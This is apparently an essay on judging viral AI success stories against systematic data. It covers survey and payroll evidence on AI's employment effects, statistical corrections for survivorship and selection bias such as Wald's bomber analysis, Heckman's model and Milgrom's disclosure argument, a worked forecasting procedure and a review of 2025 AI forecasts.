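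In a Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had made no difference to their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares these results with answers to the same question two years earlier, when 94.6% reported no difference, 2.8% an increase and 2.6% a reduction. In that earlier round, slightly more businesses reported an effect than reported using AI, so some of the answers must be mistakes or refer to uses that the survey did not count. The percentages also measure the share of businesses affected, not the number of jobs, and a manager who never advertised a post may not think of that as a reduction.

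*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. These are self-reports, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even their own speed. The executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so they may not be good judges of what it does for their staff.

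Denmark has the most careful measurements, though they are also the oldest. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect first, including software developers, journalists, accountants and customer support staff. They linked the answers of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They then compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effects were close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

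Work did change in ways that pay records do not capture. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new kinds of task, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have moved to a different occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to shift the average. The records do not measure quality, so they cannot show whether a teacher's lesson plans or a lawyer's drafts improved. They also end before agents were in wide use.

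The Danish study raises a doubt about research that relies on exposure to AI, including the November study. Like researchers in the United States, Humlum and Vestergaard found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But when they compared employers that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, they found that the adopters were not driving the fall. Something else that affected the same occupations may have caused it, or companies may have cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Borri and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing companies within the same industry and allowing for their size and finances, but they can't run the Danish check because they have no direct record of adoption.

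### How small averages and huge successes fit together

Suppose AI multiplied output tenfold at one in 1,000 businesses, all of average size, and did nothing for the rest. Total output would rise by 0.9%. An effect of that size on Danish pay would have been too small for Humlum and Vestergaard to detect. Yet the Census Bureau's panel of 1.2 million businesses would include 1,200 tenfold successes, enough for three stories a day for a year.

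A very different economy could have almost the same average. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the productivity gain in most workplace experiments at 15% to 30%. If a third of workers used AI for a tenth of their hours and were 25% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by about 0.8%, with no spectacular successes. We could not tell these two economies apart from the average or from a few success stories, since both would have some embellished stories.

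Gains on individual tasks also lead to smaller gains in pay. An earlier version of the Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), found that chatbots saved an average of 3% of work time, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, and that little of this gain reached wages. In the later version, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks. At the workplaces that gave the most support, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, but even there chatbot users' pay and hours did not change.

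### Slow diffusion or slow statistics

Forecasters disagree about what the small averages imply for the next few years. Humlum and Vestergaard cite two 2025 forecasts at opposite extremes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year, or less than 1% in total over ten years, to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

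Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the iPhone app test, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate the invention of better AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption, which depends on how quickly people, companies, laws and habits change. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and large gains came only after they redesigned their buildings and workflows, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as it was with driverless cars. On this view, the flat averages are typical of a normal technology's early years.

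People on the other side answer that the averages describe outdated technology. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), productivity studies have mostly tested tools well behind the best available. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the executives were mostly describing a period before capable agents. Between September 2025 and September 2026, agentic use on OpenRouter rose from 1.8 trillion tokens to 371 trillion, and from 8.5% of all use to 76.8%. Agents can also work through the software a company already has, without the rebuilding that factory owners had to do.

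The productivity J-curve is a theory of why the averages would lag even if the gains were large. When a general-purpose technology arrives, companies first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which depresses measured productivity, and the benefits come later. Humlum and Vestergaard think their results fit the early part of the curve. But flat productivity would be about equally likely if AI were not very useful to most companies, so it is poor evidence for either explanation.

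The slow side seems to have been right about the period up to the end of 2024. Two years after ChatGPT's release, even heavy users in the most exposed occupations were earning the same and working the same hours. The slow side also has a good reply to the OpenRouter numbers, since tokens measure how much AI people use rather than what they gain from it, and OpenRouter's customers may be keener on new tools than most companies. But the Danish result was about chatbots, and anyone who treated it as a forecast for 2026 was applying it to a different kind of system. The fall in postings after September 2025 is small and far from what Amodei predicted, but it is the first effect of its kind in this record to appear soon after a jump in what agents could do.

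Even forecasts of basic use can differ a lot. If the Census adoption rate keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it did in the past year, half of American businesses will be using AI around the end of 2029. If it keeps growing by the same percentage instead, they will reach that level in the middle of 2028. Neither forecast covers when those businesses will have reorganised their work around AI, the stage that took decades with electricity. A study like the Danish one, using payroll records from 2026 and directly measuring which employers use agents, would do more to settle the dispute than another year of adoption rates.

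## How to correct for stories that were never told

Success stories cover only the cases that someone chose to tell, while payroll records and business surveys cover companies whether or not AI helped them. Statisticians have faced the same problem with bombers, investment funds, start-ups and scientific papers, and have several ways to estimate what the missing cases would have shown. Some methods need records of the failures, while others use an assumption instead, and their estimates can change a lot depending on the assumption.

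### Wald's missing aircraft

The best-known example concerns Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version, American commanders wanted to armour their bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the parts with the fewest, because planes hit there had not returned. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the surviving documents and called most of it "plausible reconstruction". Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of each part.

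*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) includes an invented example in which 359 of 400 bombers return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. The number of hits on each of the 41 missing planes is unknown. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought them all down, and that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken.

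Let a1 be the share of all planes that returned with one hit, a2 the share with two, and so on, and let a0 be the share that returned with none. If a plane survives two hits with probability q², then the share that took two hits, including the planes that never returned, must be a2/q². Added up over every number of hits, these shares must equal the share of planes that took any hits at all, which gives

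a1/q + a2/q² + a3/q³ + a4/q⁴ = 1 - a0

The solution is q = 0.85, so one hit brought down a plane 15% of the time.

To find the weak parts, Wald also needed to know where hits landed on all the planes, including the lost ones. He assumed that hits landed in proportion to surface area. The engines made up 26.9% of the surface but had only 19.3% of the holes on returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit was therefore 0.85 × 19.3/26.9, or 61%, so 39% of engine hits were fatal. The fuselage had twice as many holes as the engines, but only 5% of hits there were fatal.

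Wald proved that the returning planes alone could not show where planes were most vulnerable. If every hole is in one area, either the enemy never hits the other areas or every hit there is fatal. To tell which, he needed outside information, such as the spread of the enemy's guns or a test with dummy bullets.

A success story is like a returning plane, but Wald knew how many planes had set out and had an independent idea of where the hits fell. A forecaster usually lacks both kinds of information. In another example, Wald supposed only that each hit lowered the chance of surviving the next by 10% to 20%, and he calculated that between 9% and 15% of planes would survive five hits. A forecaster who has to guess the number of attempts can also calculate a range, using the lowest and highest plausible guesses.

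### Closed funds and unsold start-ups

The most direct correction is to find the failures. Investment companies often close mutual funds that do badly or merge them into better ones, and many databases then drop the poor results. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, tracked every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received.

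*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. These funds had done about 4 percentage points a year worse than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average return by 0.07 points a year in a one-year sample, 0.37 points in a five-year sample and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to close after several bad years, so longer samples leave out more of the poor performers. Similarly, a list of companies that still use AI agents two years after installing them should mislead a forecaster more than a list made after two months.

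Even this correction is incomplete. Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of the missing funds, so their estimate is probably a little low.

Missing cases can also create patterns that aren't there. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown and colleagues (1992) used numerical examples to show that past returns can seem to predict future ones only because failed funds are missing. Risky funds tend to do very well or close, so the survivors have high returns in both earlier and later years. Someone who studied only surviving companies could likewise mistake a risky bet on AI for a sound strategy. But Carhart and colleagues found that leaving dead funds out of their data made good performance look less persistent. Companies had closed the funds that lost year after year, which would have shown that bad performance, at least, tends to last. So missing failures nearly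 always raise the average, but forecasters can't assume they know how the gaps affect other patterns.

Start-ups are harder to correct for, because many go years without closing or being sold. Outsiders learn what a start-up is worth only when it raises money, finds a buyer or sells shares to the public, and all of these are more likely if its value has risen. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, illustrates the problem with an extreme case. If every start-up went public when its value had grown tenfold, every measured return would be tenfold, whatever the typical start-up earned. But the share that went public each year would still be informative, because if 10% did so in the first year, then 10% had grown tenfold in a year.

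Cochrane assumed that the logarithm of a start-up's value changes each quarter by a random amount from a bell-shaped distribution, and that as value rises, the chance of new funding rises smoothly and the chance of closing falls. He then looked for the average growth rate and the spread of the changes that best fitted the returns and the timing of exits. Start-ups left the sample slowly, at a fairly steady rate. If the average growth rate had been high, nearly all of them would soon have gone public, so the average had to be low and the spread large.

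This correction cut the mean log return from 108% to 15%. A log return is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so 108% means that the investment nearly tripled and 15% means that it grew by about 16%. The first figure covers the whole time from investment to exit and the second covers one year, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the correction is still very large. The ordinary average return fell from 698% to 59%, and it stayed that high only because a few start-ups had enormous gains.

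Two reasonable corrections for the same bias can disagree. Cochrane's results barely changed when he counted every start-up still private in June 2000 as worthless. But *Risk and return characteristics of venture capital-backed entrepreneurial companies* (2011), which used a more general model of selection, found higher risk than earlier studies had, and much lower returns after allowing for market risk.

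### Heckman's model and publication bias

The economist James Heckman developed a selection model in the 1970s that has two equations. For a story about AI, one equation would predict a company's savings, and the other would predict whether the company publicises them. Luck, management and other unmeasured factors affect both. The model assumes that these unmeasured influences have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The average among publicised cases is then too high by

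ρ × σ × φ(c)/Φ(c)

where σ is the spread of savings that the first equation leaves unexplained, Φ(c) is the share of companies that publicise, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution.

Suppose that 10% of companies publicise their results. Then φ(c)/Φ(c) is about 1.75. If σ is 20 percentage points and ρ is 0.5, the average publicised saving is 17.5 points higher than the average across all companies. So if the stories average 25%, the true average is about 7.5%. But if ρ is 0.8, the true average is a loss of about 3%.

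To estimate ρ, a researcher needs a list of companies that includes those that never told a story. They also need a variable that affects publicity but not savings, such as whether a company employs a press officer. Without such a variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution. Carhart and colleagues tried Heckman's method on mutual funds and warned that a badly specified model may be a serious problem.

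Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy (2019) dealt with a similar problem in science, where journals prefer striking results. Their method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish some results than others. One version uses replications, in which other researchers repeat published experiments. Without selection, and after adjusting for differences in precision, significant originals with insignificant replications should be about as common as the reverse. The method estimates the strength of selection from how much more common they are. The other version uses many studies of one question and assumes that the true effects are unrelated to the studies' precision.

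Andrews and Kasy found that journals were more than 30 times as likely to publish an experimental economics result if it was significant at the 5% level. Suppose a field's journals contain 60 significant results and four others. If the others were one-thirtieth as likely to be published, the four stand for 120, so only a third of all the results were significant, compared with 94% of the published ones.

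A researcher could draw a random sample of viral AI stories and try to reproduce each one. METR's audit of seven claims of tenfold gains is a small step in that direction. Correcting for missing stories by comparing many studies wouldn't work here, because most stories come with no measure of precision.

### When to treat silence as bad news

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom argued that when a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it, buyers should presume the worst about anything the seller leaves out. Suppose that companies' AI support systems have satisfaction scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If customers assume that any company without a published score has the average score, 50, every company above 50 will publish. The remaining companies then average 25, so every company above 25 will publish too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent.

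The argument fails if a company may not have the evidence, a case that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If only half of companies measure satisfaction, and those that do publish whenever their score is better than customers would otherwise assume, silent companies average about 41, not much below 50. If 90% measure it, silent companies average about 24. So the more certain a forecaster is that the teller has a number, the more its absence should count against the story.

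Klarna counted 2.3 million conversations and almost certainly knew what share ended without a human agent stepping in, so leaving that share out of its announcement was a bad sign. A programmer who claims a tenfold speedup usually hasn't run a timed comparison, so the lack of one is little evidence about the true gain.

Milgrom's argument also fails if publishing is costly, if nobody can verify what a company publishes, or if the audience doesn't notice what is missing. For example, an AI company may keep a model's training details secret because competitors would use them. On social media, the bigger problem is that few readers ask about failed attempts, so the person who posts loses nothing by leaving them out.

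| Correction | Information about failures | Assumption | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's aircraft | How many planes did not return | Where hits land, and a constant risk from each hit | An engine hit is fatal 39% of the time |
| Restored mutual funds | Returns of the closed funds | Very little | Survivors overstate returns by about 1 point a year over 15 years or more |
| Cochrane's start-ups | How many closed or stayed private, and when | How value grows and how it affects funding | Mean log return falls from 108% to 15% |
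| Heckman's model | Characteristics of the unseen cases | A joint normal distribution | Savings fall from 25% to 7.5% (invented) |
| Andrews and Kasy | None, but needs replications or many studies | In the second version, effects unrelated to precision | Significant share falls from 94% to 33% (invented) |
| Milgrom's argument | None | The teller has the evidence and can prove it cheaply, and the audience notices silence | Presumed score of 0, or 24 if 90% of companies have one |

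For most viral AI stories, a forecaster has none of the information in the second column. The best substitute is a measure that addresses the same question and comes from testers who counted every attempt, such as the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index.

### Eight success stories side by side

| Claim | Who told it | Could outsiders check it? | Known denominator | Systematic measure | Outcome |
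|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson will advise cancer doctors | IBM, hospitals, the press | The quiz win, but not a medical benefit | None | Agreement with doctors, which could not show a benefit | IBM sold the business |
| Cars will soon drive themselves | Google, Tesla | Partly, from California's reports | Miles driven per takeover | Waymo's rides and crash rate | True for Waymo, years late |
| Devin completed a job from Upwork | Cognition | Yes, from the job posting | None for the video, 20 tasks at Answer.AI | 13.86% on SWE-bench | False, but agents later did about one project in six |
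| An assistant does the work of 700 agents | Klarna | Partly, from its accounts | 2.3 million chats, without the share resolved | 14% more issues resolved per hour in a field study | Believable, but easy to misread |
| Agents wrote a browser and a C compiler | Cursor, an Anthropic researcher | Yes, the code was public | Earlier Claude models, for the compiler only | None close to it | Working prototypes, then real rewrites within months |
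| GPT-5 solved ten open maths problems | An OpenAI executive | Yes, almost at once | None | Five new answers from 700 problems | False, but AI solved a famous problem seven months later |
| Two brothers run a $1.8 billion company | The New York Times | The 2025 sales, but not the value | Dozens of similar sellers | One in 1,500 funded software start-ups reaches $1 billion | 2025 sales credible, projection unconfirmed |
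| AI makes programmers ten times faster | Programmers | Rarely | Seven of 349 in METR's survey | 1.3 times as many releases | Often true of code, not of finished software |

All eight stories were based on real events, and most of the errors were in what people concluded from them. Watson did win a quiz, GPT-5 did find solutions and Medvi did sell a great many drugs. The claims that held up best went no further than the event itself. Carlini, for example, claimed only what people could see the compiler do.

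A teller's financial interest does not separate the good stories from the bad ones here, because nearly all the tellers had one. Carlini, for example, works for the company whose model wrote the compiler.

Stories that outsiders could check were not always true either, and both the Devin video and the Erdős claim were wrong. But because people could check them, the errors came out within about a month, compared with more than six years for Tesla's video. A forecaster can therefore learn something by waiting. Suppose that f, the chance that the story circulates without a real success, is 0.3 at first, and t, the chance that a real success gets publicised, is 0.9. If critics would expose 80% of false stories of a checkable kind within a month, f for a story that survives the month falls to 0.06, and the likelihood ratio for the ceiling, t/f, rises from 3 to 15. If they would expose only 5%,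 the ratio rises to only about 3.2.

A known denominator helps only if it counts the right cases. The viral claim that 95% of AI pilots fail was based on a denominator that included organisations that had never run a pilot.

These eight stories were famous enough for people to investigate, so the table can't show what share of all AI success stories hold up.

### A procedure for weighing a story

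1. Split the story into claims about the ceiling, the typical success rate and diffusion. Estimate each from systematic data before considering the story.
2. Guess the number of attempts, N, as a range. If even the low guess is well past one divided by the lower success rate under consideration, leave the typical rate alone.
3. Choose t and f according to who is telling the story, whether outsiders can check it and how long it has survived.
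4. List the numbers that the teller almost certainly has but left out.
5. Update the three estimates separately.
6. Set a date for looking at the story again.

Suppose the owner of an online furniture shop with 40 employees posts in the autumn of 2026 that AI agents have replaced the shop's 12-person support team. The agents resolve 90% of requests at a fifth of the old cost. The company that sold the software reposts the story, and two million people see it. The shop is invented, and so are the numbers that follow, except those from data described earlier.

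The question about the ceiling is whether agents can run a small shop's customer support for a year with no support team and no drop in quality. Klarna's assistant handled two thirds of chats but left the harder ones to people. The forecaster starts with a 70% probability that agents can do it.

Many shops are trying this and the software company has a motive to spread good news, so the forecaster sets t at 0.8 and f at 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.6 to 1. But the post leaves out customer satisfaction, which the owner probably measures. The forecaster guesses that 60% of posts would leave it out if agents can do the job well, and 90% if they can't. Multiplying the ratio by 0.6/0.9 lowers it to about 1.07, so the estimate for the ceiling rises from 70% to 71%. If f were 0.3 instead, the estimate would rise to 81%.

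Assuming that replacing a support team with AI is possible at all, the typical success rate is the share of shops that still have no support team a year after trying it. The forecaster thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely, so the estimate starts at their average, 25%. The Census Bureau's panel has 1.2 million businesses, of which 24.6% use AI. If one in 60 of those AI users has tried to replace its support team, the number of attempts, N, is about 5,000. At least one success is then almost certain at either rate, so the story doesn't favor one rate over the other and the estimate stays at 25%.

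Asking other shops would be far more useful. If the forecaster picked 20 shops that had tried, without regard to the result, and eight had succeeded, the likelihood ratio would be about 500 to 1 in favour of the 40% rate.

For diffusion, the forecaster wants the share of businesses that will have made this change successfully by the autumn of 2027. At the recent pace, about 33% will be using AI by then. If 5% of those try to replace a support team, the estimate before the story is

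0.70 × 0.33 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.29%

or about three businesses in 1,000. After the story it is still 0.29%, because only the first number has changed, and only from 0.70 to 0.71.

| Question | Before the post | After the post | If an independent auditor confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents do this at all? | 70% | 71% | 97% |
| Typical success rate, if they can | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of businesses by autumn 2027 | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.40% |

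The last column shows the case where an auditor has read the shop's support records and found no drop in quality, which cuts f to 0.05. This nearly settles the ceiling but doesn't change the typical rate, because one confirmed success among 5,000 attempts was certain anyway.

A popular story can also affect diffusion by persuading people. If it raised the share of AI-using businesses that try this from 5% to 6%, the estimate would rise to 0.35%, a bigger change than the post justified as evidence. Some of the new attempts would come from people who expected 90% of requests to resolve themselves, and their success rate might be below 25%.

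### How forecasters did in 2025

The procedure starts from systematic data and adjusts very little for most stories. Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey for 2025 is a partial test of this approach. The AI Digest organised the survey and recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and X, to predict benchmark scores and several other outcomes for the end of the year.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
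|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
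| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and most of the errors were underestimates. If the forecasters had cut every predicted gain by a fifth as a general precaution against hype, their forecasts would have been less accurate on four of the five benchmarks. The cut would have helped only on SWE-bench Verified.

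The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, came from forecasters putting too little weight on systematic data, not from paying too little attention to success stories. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters had given and concluded that some had not extended the existing trend, and that others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

Revenue is a harder case for the procedure because the trend itself was too slow. The starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true one at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters underestimated this growth even though they were unusually confident about AI, with half of them expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

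The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public concern, expecting more than three times the actual share of Americans to name technology as the country's top problem. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought job losses and safety fears would soon draw public attention. People who follow AI closely see such stories every day and may have assumed everyone else does too.

The survey did not measure how much viral stories influenced forecasters, so it can't show whether those who ignored the stories did better. It covers one year, and the same advances raised several of the scores, so its seven results are not independent tests. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as the rest.

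### Gaps in the systematic data

The systematic data also have selection problems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, aiming to forecast progress from the computing power used in training. Only seven systems had both an estimate of that computing power and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no public estimate of training computing power, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR time horizon.

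A forecaster who fits a trend to those seven systems is again using a selected sample, partly because companies decide what to disclose. Milgrom's presumption helps little here, since a company has competitive reasons to hide its computing power whether the figure is high or low.

The record also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so an error in the programme could affect all of them, and by Costa's calculation the 71 results amount to fewer than two equally represented sources. METR has also revised its tests. Seven systems were tested on both versions, and the ratio between two systems' time horizons tended to be larger on the new one, so a forecaster can't simply join the two series.

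Costa audited the measurements and did not score forecasts, so the audit doesn't show that forecasts based on these data are wrong. Their ranges should still be wider than the smooth curves suggest. The audit also makes a well-documented success, such as Carlini's compiler, more valuable where systematic data are sparse.

### Would discounting the stories have made forecasts too slow?

Discounting viral success stories by expecting less AI progress in general would have made forecasts too slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that few forecasts of advanced AI have resolved, so there is little to check anyone's judgement against. Revisions give a hint, because if earlier forecasts had used all the evidence, later revisions should have been about as likely to push dates back as to bring them forward. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median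 date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. One revision proves little, and the wording of the question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. But prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates.

The eight cases show that inferring a ceiling on AI progress carries the same danger. People who took the corrections of the Devin and Erdős claims as evidence against future progress underestimated how fast AI would improve, while people who believed the predicted dates for driverless cars, or expected Watson to change cancer care, overestimated it.

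A forecaster can reject a story without updating too slowly if they return to the trend in benchmark scores rather than the latest score. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. If a fake video of an agent finishing such a project had appeared that month, a forecaster would have been right to keep their estimate at 2.5% then, but badly wrong to keep it there until the following summer, when the rate was about 16%. They would have needed to estimate the speed of improvement from successive scores, because the fake video was no evidence about it.

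People who know the most about selection effects may also overcorrect for them, as METR's team may have done before it measured the acceleration at Anthropic. Forecasters can test themselves for this by writing down their median for each question and counting how many outcomes land above it. An unbiased forecaster would see 15 or more of 20 outcomes land above the median about 2% of the time. That chance is higher when one advance in AI moves many of the answers together, so the 20 questions should cover different years and different kinds of outcome.
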